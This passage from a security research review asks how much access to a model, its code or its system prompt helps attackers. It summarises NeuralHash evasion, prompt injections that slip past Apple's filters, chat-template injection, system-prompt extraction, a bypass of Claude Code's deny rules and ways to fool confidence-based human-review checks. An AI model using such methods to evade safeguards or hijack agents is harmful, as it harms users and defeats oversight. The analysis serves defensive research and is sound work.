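| Attack | Needs the model? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Give a photo another picture's hash | Yes | Succeeded on 90.81% of 10,000 photos |
| Change a photo's hash | Yes | Succeeded on 100%, in about five steps |
| Change the hash by altering very few pixels | Yes | Succeeded on 98.21%, altering 21.5 pixels on average |
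| Mirror the photo left to right | No | Changed 29% of the bits on average |
| Turn the photo upside down by flipping it | No | Changed 37% of the bits on average |
| Apply moderate JPEG compression | No | Changed about 2% of the bits on average |

The gradient attacks in the second and third rows counted as successful if they changed even one bit. But the attack in the second row also succeeded on every photo when Struppek and colleagues required it to change half of the bits, and the photos still looked much the same.

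An attacker who only wants to evade detection therefore hardly needs the model, since anyone can mirror a photo and mirror it back later. With the model, an attacker can also make changes that people don't notice and produce collisions, which could get an innocent person flagged.

Collisions are harder to produce in practice than the 90.81% success rate suggests. For each photo, the researchers targeted the closest of 20,580 hashes computed from pictures of dogs. An attacker with only a few target hashes would have less choice. The attacker would also need hashes from the real list, which Apple stored only in encrypted form. But Struppek and colleagues point out that someone who possessed illegal images could compute their hashes and expect some to be on the list.

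Apple replied that this part of the system was not meant to be secret, that the published code was a generic version and not the final one, and that the servers would run further checks. Apple (2021) had described these checks in *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features*. Apple's servers could not decrypt anything until an account had about 30 matches. They would then compute a second, independent hash from a small version of each matching photo to catch photos that someone had altered to collide. A person would look at the photos before Apple reported anyone.

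These are strong protections against false accusations. An attacker would have to plant about 30 altered photos that also fool a second hash, without a copy of that hash to test them on, and then fool a human reviewer. These protections do not prevent evasion, because the servers examine only photos that have already matched.

The blog Educated Guesswork identified only one main defence against evasion, keeping NeuralHash secret. Services that compute hashes on their own servers can do this, but Apple's design required the model to run on the device. Secrecy would also have undercut Apple's promise that outside researchers could inspect the code. The blog adds that users could avoid the scan by turning off photo uploads. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022, so its server checks were never tested against real attackers.

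### Apple Intelligence

Apple's current devices include a small language model that apps can use, for example to summarise a web page. In April 2026, RSAC, which runs a large annual security conference, described a prompt injection attack that reaches the model through web pages or emails an app gives it.

RSAC's *Rotten Apples* explains that apps can reach the model only through an operating system interface. As far as RSAC knew, neither users nor apps could read the weights. The researchers sent prompts through this interface and read the answers, so by RSAC's account they had black-box access, even though the model ran on their own machine.

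RSAC believes that Apple uses one filter to check the prompt before it reaches the model and another to check the answer before it reaches the app. If either filter finds harmful text, the request fails. Apple has not published the details, and the researchers inferred this design from how the system behaved.

The attack therefore needed two parts. The researchers placed odd-looking text before and after the hidden instruction, which triggered the model to follow that instruction instead of the app's. They also disguised the harmful text so that the filters did not recognise it, although it appeared normally on the user's screen.

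RSAC says that the trigger was produced by optimisation, but doesn't say which model was used. The method comes from *Neural Exec* (2024), which generated a separate trigger for each of four language models. Those triggers made the models carry out the injected instruction 91% of the time on average, at least twice as often as the best existing trigger. RSAC could have optimised its trigger on a public model and relied on it also working on Apple's, or used the answers from Apple's interface to guide the search.

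Apple had also given developers a more direct way to study the model. Its *Foundation Models adapter training* describes a toolkit that registered developers could download to teach the model new skills. The toolkit included a version of the base model that they could run and train with ordinary Python on a Mac or Linux machine. Training requires gradients, which attacks such as GCG also use, so a developer could probably have adapted the toolkit to run one.

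RSAC does not mention using the toolkit, and its account does not show that anyone extracted the weights from a device. Apple has since stopped supporting such training. A reply in the Apple developer forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* says that support ended with version 27 of Apple's operating systems but gives no reason.

The researchers tested the attack on 100 prompts, assembled at random from app instructions, Wikipedia paragraphs, and offensive or harmful sentences. The attack made the model output the chosen sentence for 76 of them. Given the sample size, the true rate for such prompts is probably between about 67% and 84%. RSAC did not report how often a plain instruction would have worked in place of the trigger, so the result does not show how much the optimisation contributed.

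The consequences for users are less certain. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* warns that an attacker might reach health data or family videos through apps that use the model, but in the reported test, the attack only made the model repeat sentences. RSAC also estimated from the number of App Store reviews that 100,000 to 1 million people used vulnerable apps. This estimate is very rough because it assumes that 0.5% to 5% of customers write a review.

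RSAC reported the attack to Apple on 15 October 2025 and found no sign that criminals had used it. Apple added protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, which it released on 24 March 2026. Neither company has said what changed.

### How many apps contain readable models

*NeuroDeX* (2025) cites a 2021 study of apps with machine-learning models by Sun and colleagues, who found that the models were unprotected in 41% of the apps. The researchers could also extract 66% of the protected models. In total, an attacker could get the models from about 80% of the apps.

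*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, describes a later, larger study that extracted 16,500 models by analyzing more than 200,000 Android apps. It also covers DeMistify, a tool that can run an app's model through the app's own code and worked on 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps. REOM, the tool used on SafetyCore, converted 92.6% of 244 models into a form that supports computing gradients.

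Encryption stops some attempts to copy models. In a small trial for *THEMIS* (2025), a standard method of copying decrypted models from memory failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. Some apps used unfamiliar decryption functions, so the method copied the wrong data. In other cases it recovered a model without the information needed to use it, such as how to prepare the inputs.

Some of Apple's own model files are also readable. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, collected 1,137 model files from Apple's operating systems and found unencrypted weights in 368 of them, or 32%. This is a share of files rather than distinct models, because many of the files are copies of the same model for different devices. The count is also approximate, because the researchers checked samples of each file for plausible numbers, a method that can miss weights stored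 elsewhere in the file or mistake a block of identical values for weights.

### What attackers can do with them

Readable weights do not always lead to a working attack. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on mobile AI security, describes an attack on 53 Android apps whose developers had built their models from public ones. The attackers identified the public model behind each app and used it to build a similar model whose gradients they could compute. They succeeded on 38 of the apps (72%).

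Huang and colleagues argue that such attacks are often impractical because the user normally controls what the model sees. For example, an attacker has no opportunity to alter a photo that someone takes of their own skin to check for cancer. This objection is fair for many apps, but it does not apply to antivirus products, spam filters or SafetyCore, which judge material that other people send.

One model delivered this way is Apple's text message filter, which sorts messages into types such as promotions and transactions. Agyemang and colleagues tested its Indian-English version on 20 messages, all of which it classified correctly at first. After they inserted invisible characters between the letters, it misclassified 13. Replacing the Latin letters with similar-looking Cyrillic ones changed the classification of 10.

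The same invisible characters changed 14 of 20 results for the US-English version. This is weak evidence of what would happen on real phones, because the researchers could not find the component that turns text into numbers for this model and used an invented replacement.

None of these attacks on the filter used gradients or required seeing the weights. The copy was useful mainly for checking which attacks worked. Attackers may not need to alter phishing messages at all. Apple's filters labelled eight or nine of ten unaltered phishing messages as transactions, though the researchers did not test whether these would have reached a real inbox.

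Agyemang and colleagues did not report the filter's weaknesses to Apple, because they considered them accuracy problems, not security flaws. They did report three other findings, including a model that crashes any app that loads it. Apple reproduced the crash but declined to treat any of the three as a security problem. For the filter, the researchers suggest removing invisible characters and detecting lookalike letters before classifying a message, but have not tested either measure.

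## Leaked application code and system prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, runs partly on the customer's computer. The model stays on Anthropic's servers, but a program on the customer's machine, called the harness, sends it instructions, runs the commands it generates and determines which of them need the user's permission. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the harness's readable source code.

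Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code shipped with its source map, a debugging file that links a program's compressed code back to the original. Developers usually compress programs like this before release, which shortens the names and strips the comments. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File*, Anthropic's build software creates source maps by default, and nobody had excluded this one from the release. The security researcher Chaofan Shou found the file and posted about it, and within hours other people had copied about 512,000 lines of code in 1,900 files, including system prompts.

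Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that the leak did not include Claude's weights. Anthropic said the leak exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials and called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Roy Paz of the security company LayerX suspected that someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards, but Anthropic denied this. Anthropic withdrew the version and sent a takedown notice, but according to VentureBeat, programmers had already rewritten the program in other languages.

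Anyone who reads the code has gray-box access to Claude Code, because they know the instructions and checks that surround the model.

### What the code can tell an attacker

A coding agent reads files and web pages written by strangers, so prompt injection is the main concern. The harness places an injected instruction in the middle of a much longer text before the model sees it. An attacker who knows that text can word the instruction to fit, or optimise the attack on a stand-in model using the same text. If the text used for optimisation differs from the text the harness uses, the attack can fail, as probably happened in the original tests of SecAlign.

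The code also shows how the program shortens long conversations to fit the limited amount of text a model can read at once. *Inside Claude Code* reports that the program first trims old tool outputs, then summarises the recent session, and finally compresses the whole conversation and adds back recently used files and current plans. An injected instruction stops working once the program removes it, so an attacker would want to know which kinds of text the program keeps longest.

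The leaked code also shows an attacker where the checks are, which they would otherwise learn mostly by triggering them. VentureBeat counts 23 checks that run in sequence on every command Claude Code sends to the operating system.

### Predictions, flaws and harm

Security firms quickly predicted attacks. Jun Zhou of Straiker, a company that sells security for AI agents, argued that an instruction hidden in a project's files could survive the shortening and then look like the user's own request. Paz thought the code might help sophisticated attackers work around Anthropic's safeguards. Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium was more restrained, saying in SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* that the code gives meaningful insight into how the tool resists abuse but isn't a foolproof roadmap to exploiting it.

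Within days, researchers found a flaw. Claude Code lets developers write deny rules, which forbid particular commands. Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* reports that in some cases the program skipped these rules and asked the user for permission instead. A user who approved the request would run a command that their rule prohibited, and Adversa AI warns that some automated setups approve such requests automatically. The company demonstrated the flaw with a harmless command. In its tests, Claude itself refused some obviously malicious commands, which gave some protection where the rules failed.

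The researchers found this flaw by examining the leaked source, according to Salmon (2026) in *Claude Code flaw leaves deny rules vulnerable in long workflows*. Adversa AI quotes a comment in which Anthropic's programmers explain their reasoning. The leaked source also contained a newer component that applied the rules correctly, but the public version did not use it. Adversa AI reported on 4 April that Anthropic appeared to have fixed the problem in version 2.1.90.

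Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* links three more flaws to the leak and says an attacker could combine them to run commands and steal credentials. Anthropic closed the reports on two of them as "Informative" and compared the feature involved to one in Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. Phoenix Security replied that the Git feature had led to seven recorded vulnerabilities since 2020, and that Git's developers had added protections after each one. Phoenix Security's attack still worked on Claude Code 2.1.91, the latest version on 3 April.

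Researchers had also found serious flaws in Claude Code before the leak. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes two that Check Point Research disclosed in February 2026. One let a malicious project run commands before the user had agreed to trust it, and the other could send the user's access tokens to an attacker. Anthropic fixed them in versions 1.0.111 and 2.0.65. The leak probably made such flaws quicker to find, but nobody has measured by how much.

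The first documented harm came from fake copies of the leaked program and did not depend on the leaked code. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* reports that criminals were offering these copies on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, within 24 hours of the leak. The downloads installed Vidar, which steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and GhostSocks, which routes other people's internet traffic through the victim's computer. The same operation had been running since February and had imitated more than 25 software brands, so the leak only gave the criminals another brand to imitate. Trend Micro found 104 repositories with related keywords created within a week of the leak, and confirmed that two of them distributed malware.

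### What the shipped program already revealed

Some programmers thought the headlines exaggerated the damage. One commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that every customer already had the code in compressed form, with the prompts stored in it as plain text. VentureBeat, which took the leak very seriously, conceded that anyone could already extract the prompts. Anthropic had exposed the original code of an early version in February 2025.

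This objection is strongest for the system prompts, because compression does not change their wording. It is weaker for the checks, because the readable version has the original names, the division into files and the programmers' comments, which make it much easier to see what a check is supposed to do and where it might fail. Compression normally removes comments like the one Adversa AI quotes.

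An attacker can also test the harness without understanding its code. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with models from MiniMax, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek instead of the companies' own. Their automated attacker could see the task and the public tool descriptions, but not the private instructions or safety logic. It experimented on one set of tasks, recorded why its attacks worked, and then had one attempt at each new task. It succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the best existing method. Hiding the instructions did not keep these agents safe, though the attacker might have succeeded more often if it had seen them. When the researchers repaired the conditions that the attacks relied on, the success rate on one of the three sets of tasks fell by 41 percentage points.

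### The measured value of the chat template

The best controlled experiments concern the chat template, the fixed format that marks which parts of a text come from the system, the user, the model or a tool. The leaked code may not have contained Claude's template, because a program like Claude Code normally sends labelled messages to the provider, whose server then adds the markers.

Models learn to give more weight to text from the system and the user than to text from a tool. An attacker who knows the markers that the chat template uses to separate these sources can put them into a web page or email, so that the injected instruction looks like a message from the user. *ChatBug* (2024) had already described how users can jailbreak a model by departing from the template's expected format to get harmful answers.

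Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, measured the effect on prompt injection. They hid instructions in tool outputs, either as plain text or wrapped in a template, and counted how often the agent carried them out. The attacker could not see the user's request or the agent's internal prompts. The table gives success rates on InjecAgent, a set of tests that includes stealing data, for six models with public templates. The middle column averages the results for templates that belong to other models:

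| Target | Plain text | Another model's template | The target's own template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 8.6% | 10.1% | 39.4% |
| GPT-oss | 0.2% | 0.2% | 14.1% |
| Llama-4 | 50.1% | 24.9% | 79.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 57.2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 15.6% | 26.1% | 67.3% |
| Grok-2 | 16.4% | 6.3% | 16.6% |
| Average | 15.2% | 11.3% | 45.7% |

Using the right template tripled the attack's average success rate, while using a wrong one lowered it slightly. In a second set of tests, which simulated banking, travel and workplace chat, the average success rate was 5% with plain text, 9% with another model's template and 32% with the right one. In the first set, the right template barely helped against Grok-2. Chang and colleagues attribute this to Grok-2's template, which separates the speakers only lightly, so imitating it gives the attacker's text little authority.

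The markers made an even larger difference when the tool output contained a hidden, invented conversation in which a user and an assistant gradually agree to the harmful action. On InjecAgent, the attack succeeded 8% of the time when the speakers were labelled in plain text and 52% when they were labelled with the target's own markers.

An attacker does not always need the exact template. Qwen-3's template worked 53.7% of the time on Kimi-K2, which has a similar one. Chang and colleagues also tried seven public templates on three models whose templates are secret. On InjecAgent, the average success rate rose from 9.6% with plain text to 12.6% on GPT-4o, from 2.3% to 20.1% on Grok-3, and from 1.4% to 14.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best template for each model did much better, reaching 50.9% on Grok-3, but an attacker would need test queries to find it. All these models date from 2025 or earlier,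 and newer ones may be better at ignoring false markers.

An attacker who does not know which model an agent uses can include many templates at once. On the three models tested, this beat plain text every time. However, the mixture always included the target's own template, so the result applies to an attacker who can't tell which public template is in use, but not to one who faces an unpublished template.

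A provider could change its template, but the model has learned to rely on the old one. In *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025), researchers retrained Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to use Llama 3's template, and its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 41.2 to 28.8. They used only 10,000 examples and a single pass through them, so more careful retraining might lower the score less. The paper also proposes a way to infer which of a set of public templates a model uses. Removing the markers from outside text, as StruQ does, is a more direct defence. The filter has to catch more than exact copies, because Chang and colleagues found that slightly altered markers also worked in attacks.

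### The measured value of the system prompt

There is much less evidence about the system prompt. No published experiment appears to compare the same attack with and without the full system prompt. The closest experiments test a few facts that a prompt might contain.

*AgentDojo* (2024), which introduced the second set of tests above, used an injected message written as if it came from the user, with both the user and the model named. Knowing both names raised the success rate by only 1.9 percentage points, while wrong guesses weakened the attack significantly. In a similar test in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025), the correct names raised the success rate by 4.1 points, and wrong names lowered it slightly.

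System prompts also list the agent's tools, and experiments by Chang and colleagues give some indication of how much an attacker gains from knowing the tools' names. The researchers added an imitation tool call to their injected text. On InjecAgent, where the attacker knew the real tool names, this raised the average success rate by 7 points across five models. In the other set of tests, where the attacker did not know the names and referred only to "certain tools", the gain was 9 points. The two sets differ in many ways, but the names were clearly not essential.

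In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) offer the explanation that the agent's input already contains the tool descriptions and other details needed to carry out an action. The attacker doesn't have to supply them, only to inject text that gets the model to use them. Hofer and colleagues did not test this for system prompts, because they assumed that every attacker knew the prompt templates and the tools. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes a model trained to attack the company's other models, assumes that the attacker knows less. That attacker typically sees the user's latest message and the original tool output, and can send the target a limited number of queries.

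*Jailbreaking GPT-4V via Self-Adversarial Attacks with System Prompts* (2023) describes how researchers extracted the system prompt of GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images, then had the same model look for weaknesses in the prompt and turn it into jailbreaks. About 39% of the jailbreaks succeeded within two rounds. That figure does not show how much the stolen prompt contributed, since a capable model can also write jailbreaks without a stolen prompt.

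A system prompt can be more useful when it points to a weakness elsewhere in the application. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) cites a reported flaw in Windsurf, another coding agent. The underlying problem was a poorly protected tool, but the leaked prompt could help an attacker find the tool and misuse it to steal configuration files.

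### Published and extracted prompts

Many system prompts are already public. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) notes that some companies now publish certain prompts, sometimes after public pressure, while others tell their models to keep theirs confidential. Some governments require AI vendors to disclose system prompts for compliance.

Users can also often get a model to reveal its system prompt. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites a study in which 92.2% of 14,904 customised versions of ChatGPT were vulnerable to this. *Just Ask* (2026) extracts prompts from leading models through ordinary chat access. It counts an extraction as successful if repeated attempts and different methods give consistent text. This is good evidence but not proof, because a model could make up the same text each time.

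A published prompt can leave out most of what the model receives. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, collected 407 prompts from 62 companies, most of them leaked or reconstructed. For five Claude models they could compare Anthropic's published prompt with a leaked one:

| | Published | Leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 3,080 words | 20,215 words |
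| Share about tools and procedures | 17.1% | 57.2% |
| Share about safety policy | 34.5% | 8.9% |

For four of the five models, the leaked text contained 76% to 94% of the published text's five-word sequences, which suggests the leaked prompts are largely genuine. The shares of text in each category are rougher estimates, because a simple program sorted the text by keywords and got 35 of 48 sample passages right. Most of the extra 17,000 words deal with tools and procedures. An attacker trying to hijack an agent would probably find these more useful than the published safety rules, but no experiment has compared the two.

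## Experiments that vary what the attacker knows

Researchers must attack the same target with and without a piece of information, keeping everything else the same, to measure how much it helps an attacker. Most of the studies covered so far had other aims, but two came close to this comparison. Tan and colleagues ran GCG on the target, on its base model and on unrelated models, and Yang and colleagues ran it with and without checkpoints.

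### Why figures from separate papers mislead

Suppose one paper reports a 90% success rate for an attacker with the target's weights, and another reports 60% for an attacker with log probabilities. The two experiments probably also differed in search method, number of attempts allowed, judge and target model. Any of these differences could account for the 30-point gap.

The same problem can arise within a single paper. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* tests models against a black-box jailbreak, a gray-box one that uses log probabilities, and the white-box AutoDAN, each with its developers' settings. This is a sensible way to cover a range of attacks, but it can't show how much the access itself helps an attacker, because the attacks also differ in method.

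Query counts are also hard to compare. *WADBERT* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious web requests, reports that an attack using gradients averaged 6.93 queries on one dataset and 56.72 on another. The paper warns against comparing these numbers with the query budgets of black-box attacks.

The names given to attacks can also mislead. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that direct attacks on hate-speech detectors typically succeeded 80% to 99% of the time, compared with 21% to 52% for attacks developed on a stand-in model. It also reports typical success rates of 17% to 42% for "white-box" attacks, but in these the attacker has the gradients of the stand-in, not of the detector. A reader who assumed the usual meaning of "white-box" would wrongly conclude that having the detector's weights makes attacks less successful.

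### A classification of 164 image attacks

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, sorted 164 attacks on image classifiers by what the attacker has. They used "black-box" for any attacker without the weights, so many of these attacks are gray-box in this report's terms. Their classification has four parts:

| Part | Levels |
|---|---|
| Queries before the final attack | None, or some |
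| What the target returns | The label, the scores of the few most likely classes, or all scores |
| How far the attacker's data overlaps with the target's training data | Not at all, partly, or completely |
| How much of this data the attacker has | Too little to train a useful model, or enough |

The target's output matters only if the attacker can send queries, so there are 24 combinations. Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of them. They found only one attack for targets that return just the few highest scores, although many commercial services work this way. They found more than 20 attacks that used only the label and no data.

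### Why more information can produce a weaker attack

Suya and colleagues tried to fill one of these gaps. Their attacker tries to make the classifier give a particular wrong label, sees only the top label and its score, and may send up to 100,000 queries. They adapted Square Attack, an efficient random search that normally needs all the scores. Their version clearly beat the one existing attack for this setting and succeeded more than 30% of the time. But for most query budgets, it did worse than SignFlip, which uses only the top label.

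The extra score cannot actually have hurt the attacker, who could have ignored it and run SignFlip. In general, if V(I) is the success rate of the best possible attack using information I, then

V(label) ≤ V(label and top score) ≤ V(all scores)

Testing one known attack gives only a lower limit on V, as with GCG on SecAlign. Suppose the best label-only attack succeeds 40% of the time and the best attack designed to use scores succeeds 30% of the time. An attacker who sees scores can still reach 40% by using the label-only attack. The experiment has found no use for the scores, though one may still exist.

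This score is hard to use partly because the attacker sees the desired label's score only while that label is ranked first. The search therefore has to start from a picture that the classifier already gives the desired label and move towards the original picture without losing that label. An attacker who sees every score doesn't have this restriction. With 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded about 20% of the time, while attacks with all the scores succeeded almost every time.

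### Giving every attack the same stand-ins

A new attack can also look better than an old one because it has more to work with. The developers of an attack called ODS-RGF reported that it needed fewer queries than Square Attack. Both attacks used all the target's scores, but ODS-RGF also used four stand-in models to choose promising changes. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same stand-ins in the simplest way they could think of. They first made adversarial images on the stand-ins and sent those to the target, then ran Square Attack only on the images that had failed to transfer:

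| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack without stand-ins | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack with stand-ins | 100% | 117 |

The supposedly weaker attack needed less than a tenth as many queries on average. Its average of 117 could still include some hard images. For example, the average would be 117 if the attack succeeded on the first query for 95% of the images and needed the usual 2,317 more for the other 5%.

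Comparing attacks after the same number of steps can also be unfair. Suya and colleagues ran several variants of FGSM on stand-ins for longer than the usual 40 steps. The success rate of one variant, MIDI-FGSM, on the target rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. After 100 steps it still did slightly worse than another variant, SMI-FGSM, but each of its steps took about half as long, and it did better when both had 30 minutes of computing time. The researchers recommend comparing attacks by running time, which is closer to what an attacker cares about.

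In the same tests, the attacks fooled the stand-ins almost immediately, while their success on the target kept rising long afterwards. On a target trained to resist adversarial images, however, success peaked after about ten steps and then fell. An attacker who sees only the stand-ins can't tell which is happening, so a few queries to the target would help by showing when to stop.

### A bound on the number of queries

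Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose a general formula for what each kind of response is worth. They treat an attack as an attempt to learn an unknown fact T, such as the text of a hidden system prompt, from a series of responses Z. Their bound is

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

Here N is the number of queries, ε is the probability of failure the attacker will accept, and I is the most information about T, in bits, that one response can reveal on average. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

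An attacker who accepts a 1% risk of failure needs log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits. If each response leaks 0.01 bits, the formula requires at least 665 queries. If the provider also returns token probabilities and the leak rises to 0.1 bits per response, the minimum falls to 67.

Kaneko and Baldwin tested this on seven language models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and versions of Llama 4. The attacks tried to extract system prompts, jailbreak the models, or recover text that the researchers had made the models forget. Approximate query counts were:

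| What the attacker sees | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 1,000 |
| Answers and token probabilities | 100 |
| Answers and the full visible reasoning | A few dozen |

This is close to the ideal experiment, because the attacks and models stay the same while the responses become more detailed. One attack was a version of GCG that picks tokens by how much they favour agreement over refusal. It used the model's probabilities when they were available and otherwise estimated them from sampled text. In another, a second language model rewrote the request after each refusal, using whatever information the target had returned. For these two attacks, halving the leak roughly doubled the number of queries needed. A third attack only paraphrased the request and did not use the extra information, and its query counts did not follow this pattern.

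The size of the effect is less certain. The abstract gives the figures above, but the results section says that revealing both reasoning and probabilities cut the number of queries by only about a factor of ten. The conclusion says that the number of queries needed for jailbreaks fell from thousands to tens, although the researchers stopped every attack at 2,000 queries.

### Where the bound fails

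The formula is wrong when T has only two possible values, as in Kaneko and Baldwin's description of a jailbreak, which either succeeds or fails. If a response reveals T, it leaks one bit and the attacker needs one query, but the formula gives seven. The formula can also be wrong when leaks are weak. Suppose one response in a hundred reveals T and the others reveal nothing, so the average leak is 0.01 bits. After 390 queries, there is a 2% chance that the attacker still hasn't seen T, in which case a guess is right half the time. The risk of failure is therefore 1% after 390 queries, while the formula gives 665.

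The mistake is in the proof. Learning a yes-or-no fact can never take more than one bit in total, however small ε is, so the argument cannot produce a requirement of 6.64 bits. For two equally likely values, the same reasoning supports only

N ≥ (1 − h(ε)) / I

where h(ε) is the uncertainty that remains when the attacker is wrong with probability ε. With ε at 1%, h is 0.08 bits, and a leak of 0.01 bits gives a minimum of 92 queries instead of 665.

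For secrets with many possible values, the paper has a separate argument that works better. If there are K equally likely values and each response leaks independently of the others, then

N ≥ ((1 − ε) · log₂ K − 1) / I

For a 1% risk, this is at least as strict as the simple formula when K exceeds about 211. K is far larger than that for a system prompt, so the simple formula greatly underestimates the number of queries needed. At 0.1 bits per response, exactly recovering a prompt with 1,000 bits of unknown information would take at least 9,890 queries, whereas the simple formula gives 67. Real attackers also choose each query based on earlier responses, so the assumption of independence is doubtful.

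The experiments do not establish that the formula holds for jailbreaks. A straight inverse relationship between leak and queries is compatible with many different minimum query counts. The relationship may also have a simpler cause. The paper defines T as something the attacker works out from the model's reply. If the reply alone shows whether the jailbreak worked, token probabilities can't add any information about T, and the leak depends only on how often the attack succeeds. An attack that works once in 100 tries then leaks 0.081 bits per response, and one that works once in 1,000 leaks 0.011. The second needs ten times as many queries and leaks about one-seventh as much, so leak and query count would appear inversely related whatever the attacker saw.

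The researchers got visible reasoning from GPT-4o mini and the three OLMo 2 models by asking them to think step by step. This can change how a model answers, so unless the models also reasoned this way in the answer-only tests, the comparison may have changed the models' behavior as well as what the attacker could see. The measured query counts are still evidence that extra output can save an attacker many queries, but a provider should not use the formula to set a safe query limit.

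### One text classifier, three attackers

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, varied what the attacker knew about a defence. Many companies use a language model to sort text, such as news articles by topic, and have a person check any answer the model is unsure of. The researchers tested whether this check catches prompt injections that change the label. They set it to flag about 5% of ordinary articles.

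One attacker does not know about the check and adds a note asserting a false label. Another knows about it and adds one more sentence claiming that the label is certain. Neither sends the model any queries. The table shows how often the false label got through without an alarm:

| Model | Unaware of the check | Aware of the check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 40% | 98% |
| Kimi-K3 | 14% | 100% |
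| Qwen3.8-Flash | 17% | 99% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 1% | 70% |
| Jev 1.14 | 6% | 9% |

The last two are specialised models that choose between options rather than write text. On the other three, the extra sentence changed more labels and made the models more confident in the false ones. The attacker needed very little knowledge for this and could have guessed that such a check existed.

A third attacker could also query the model, and used the probabilities it returned to search for the best combination of handwritten phrases. This attacker succeeded 98% to 100% of the time on the three language models, no better than the second. On Qwen3.8-Flash, the search arrived at the second attacker's text. The second attacker had left almost no room for improvement, so these results don't show that query access is worthless. A test on a better-defended classifier could show a difference.

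Such a classifier was achievable. When Yao and colleagues marked the article as data and put explicit rules against following its instructions in the system message, the second attacker changed only 1% to 3% of labels on the language models. When the same rules came after the question, the attacker still changed 33% of labels on one of these models, and a brief warning did not stop the attack.

The study also shows how much the share of missed attacks can vary when the attacker's access stays the same. On GPT-6 Luna, the check missed 67% of the first attacker's successful injections in one run and 36% in another run that used different articles. Even with the same test articles, the share missed ranged from 24% to 64% depending on which 100 ordinary articles the researchers used to set the alarm.

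### The watermark-removal contest

In late 2024, a contest at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, had separate tracks for attackers with different knowledge. Teams attacked detectors for invisible watermarks, which are signals hidden in AI-generated images to make them recognisable. In the "beige-box" track of Erasing the Invisible (2024), the organisers told teams which watermarking method each image used, but not its secret settings. In the black-box track, they told teams nothing about the method.

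Ding, An and colleagues, in *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"*, count 2,722 submissions from 298 teams. On average, the top five teams in both tracks removed the watermark from at least 89% of images. The same team won both tracks, and another team, Team-SHARIF, finished in the top three of both. Lower scores are better:

| Team and track | Images still detected | Loss of image quality | Total score |
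|---|---|---|---|
| Winner, method known | 3.7% | 0.153 | 0.157 |
| Winner, method unknown | 4.3% | 0.136 | 0.143 |
| Team-SHARIF, method known | 12.7% | 0.222 | 0.256 |
| Team-SHARIF, method unknown | 6.3% | 0.158 | 0.170 |

Both teams got a better total when they did not know the method. However, the tracks are not comparable. Each had its own set of 300 images, and the watermarks in one set may have been easier to remove. Erasing the Invisible also offered a larger first prize for the black-box track ($3,200 compared with $1,200), so teams had more reason to work on it.

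The black-box attackers also knew more than the name suggests. In *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*, Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025) describe how they sorted the 300 images by hand according to visible traces, such as marks along the border or regular patterns in the image's frequencies. For three of the four groups, they then reused techniques from the other track. One technique trained a network on pairs of images carrying opposite hidden messages, so that it learned to cancel the message. Another shifted the picture sideways by seven pixels. Both tracks also let teams check their scores up to five times a day, so even the black-box attackers got regular feedback from the detector.

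Even the winner's small advantage in detection with the known method is hard to interpret. An earlier version of part of that entry left only 2.3% of images detected but damaged them more. Shamshad and colleagues accepted a rise to 3.7% to get better-looking images, and that rise was larger than the gap between the tracks. To measure how much knowing the method helps, the organisers could have given every team the same images and revealed the method to a randomly chosen half of the teams.

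### Conditions for a fair comparison

*What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (2026) is a good model for such experiments, although it concerns privacy. In a split language model, the customer's device runs some of the layers and sends the intermediate results to a server, where an attacker tries to reconstruct the customer's text. One attacker sees only these results, while another also sees gradients exchanged during training. Both attack the same ten trained models and the same 256 documents. The researchers fixed their main plan in advance, including the rule that a gain would count only if the lower end of its 95% interval exceeded two percentage points. They calculated the interval by resampling both documents and models, so that one unusual model could not determine the finding.

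Adversarial attacks need some further precautions, because the attacker is searching for an input and may search badly:

- The attacker with more information should be free to use every method available to the one with less. Otherwise the comparison may repeat the result with SignFlip, where the better-informed attacker lost.
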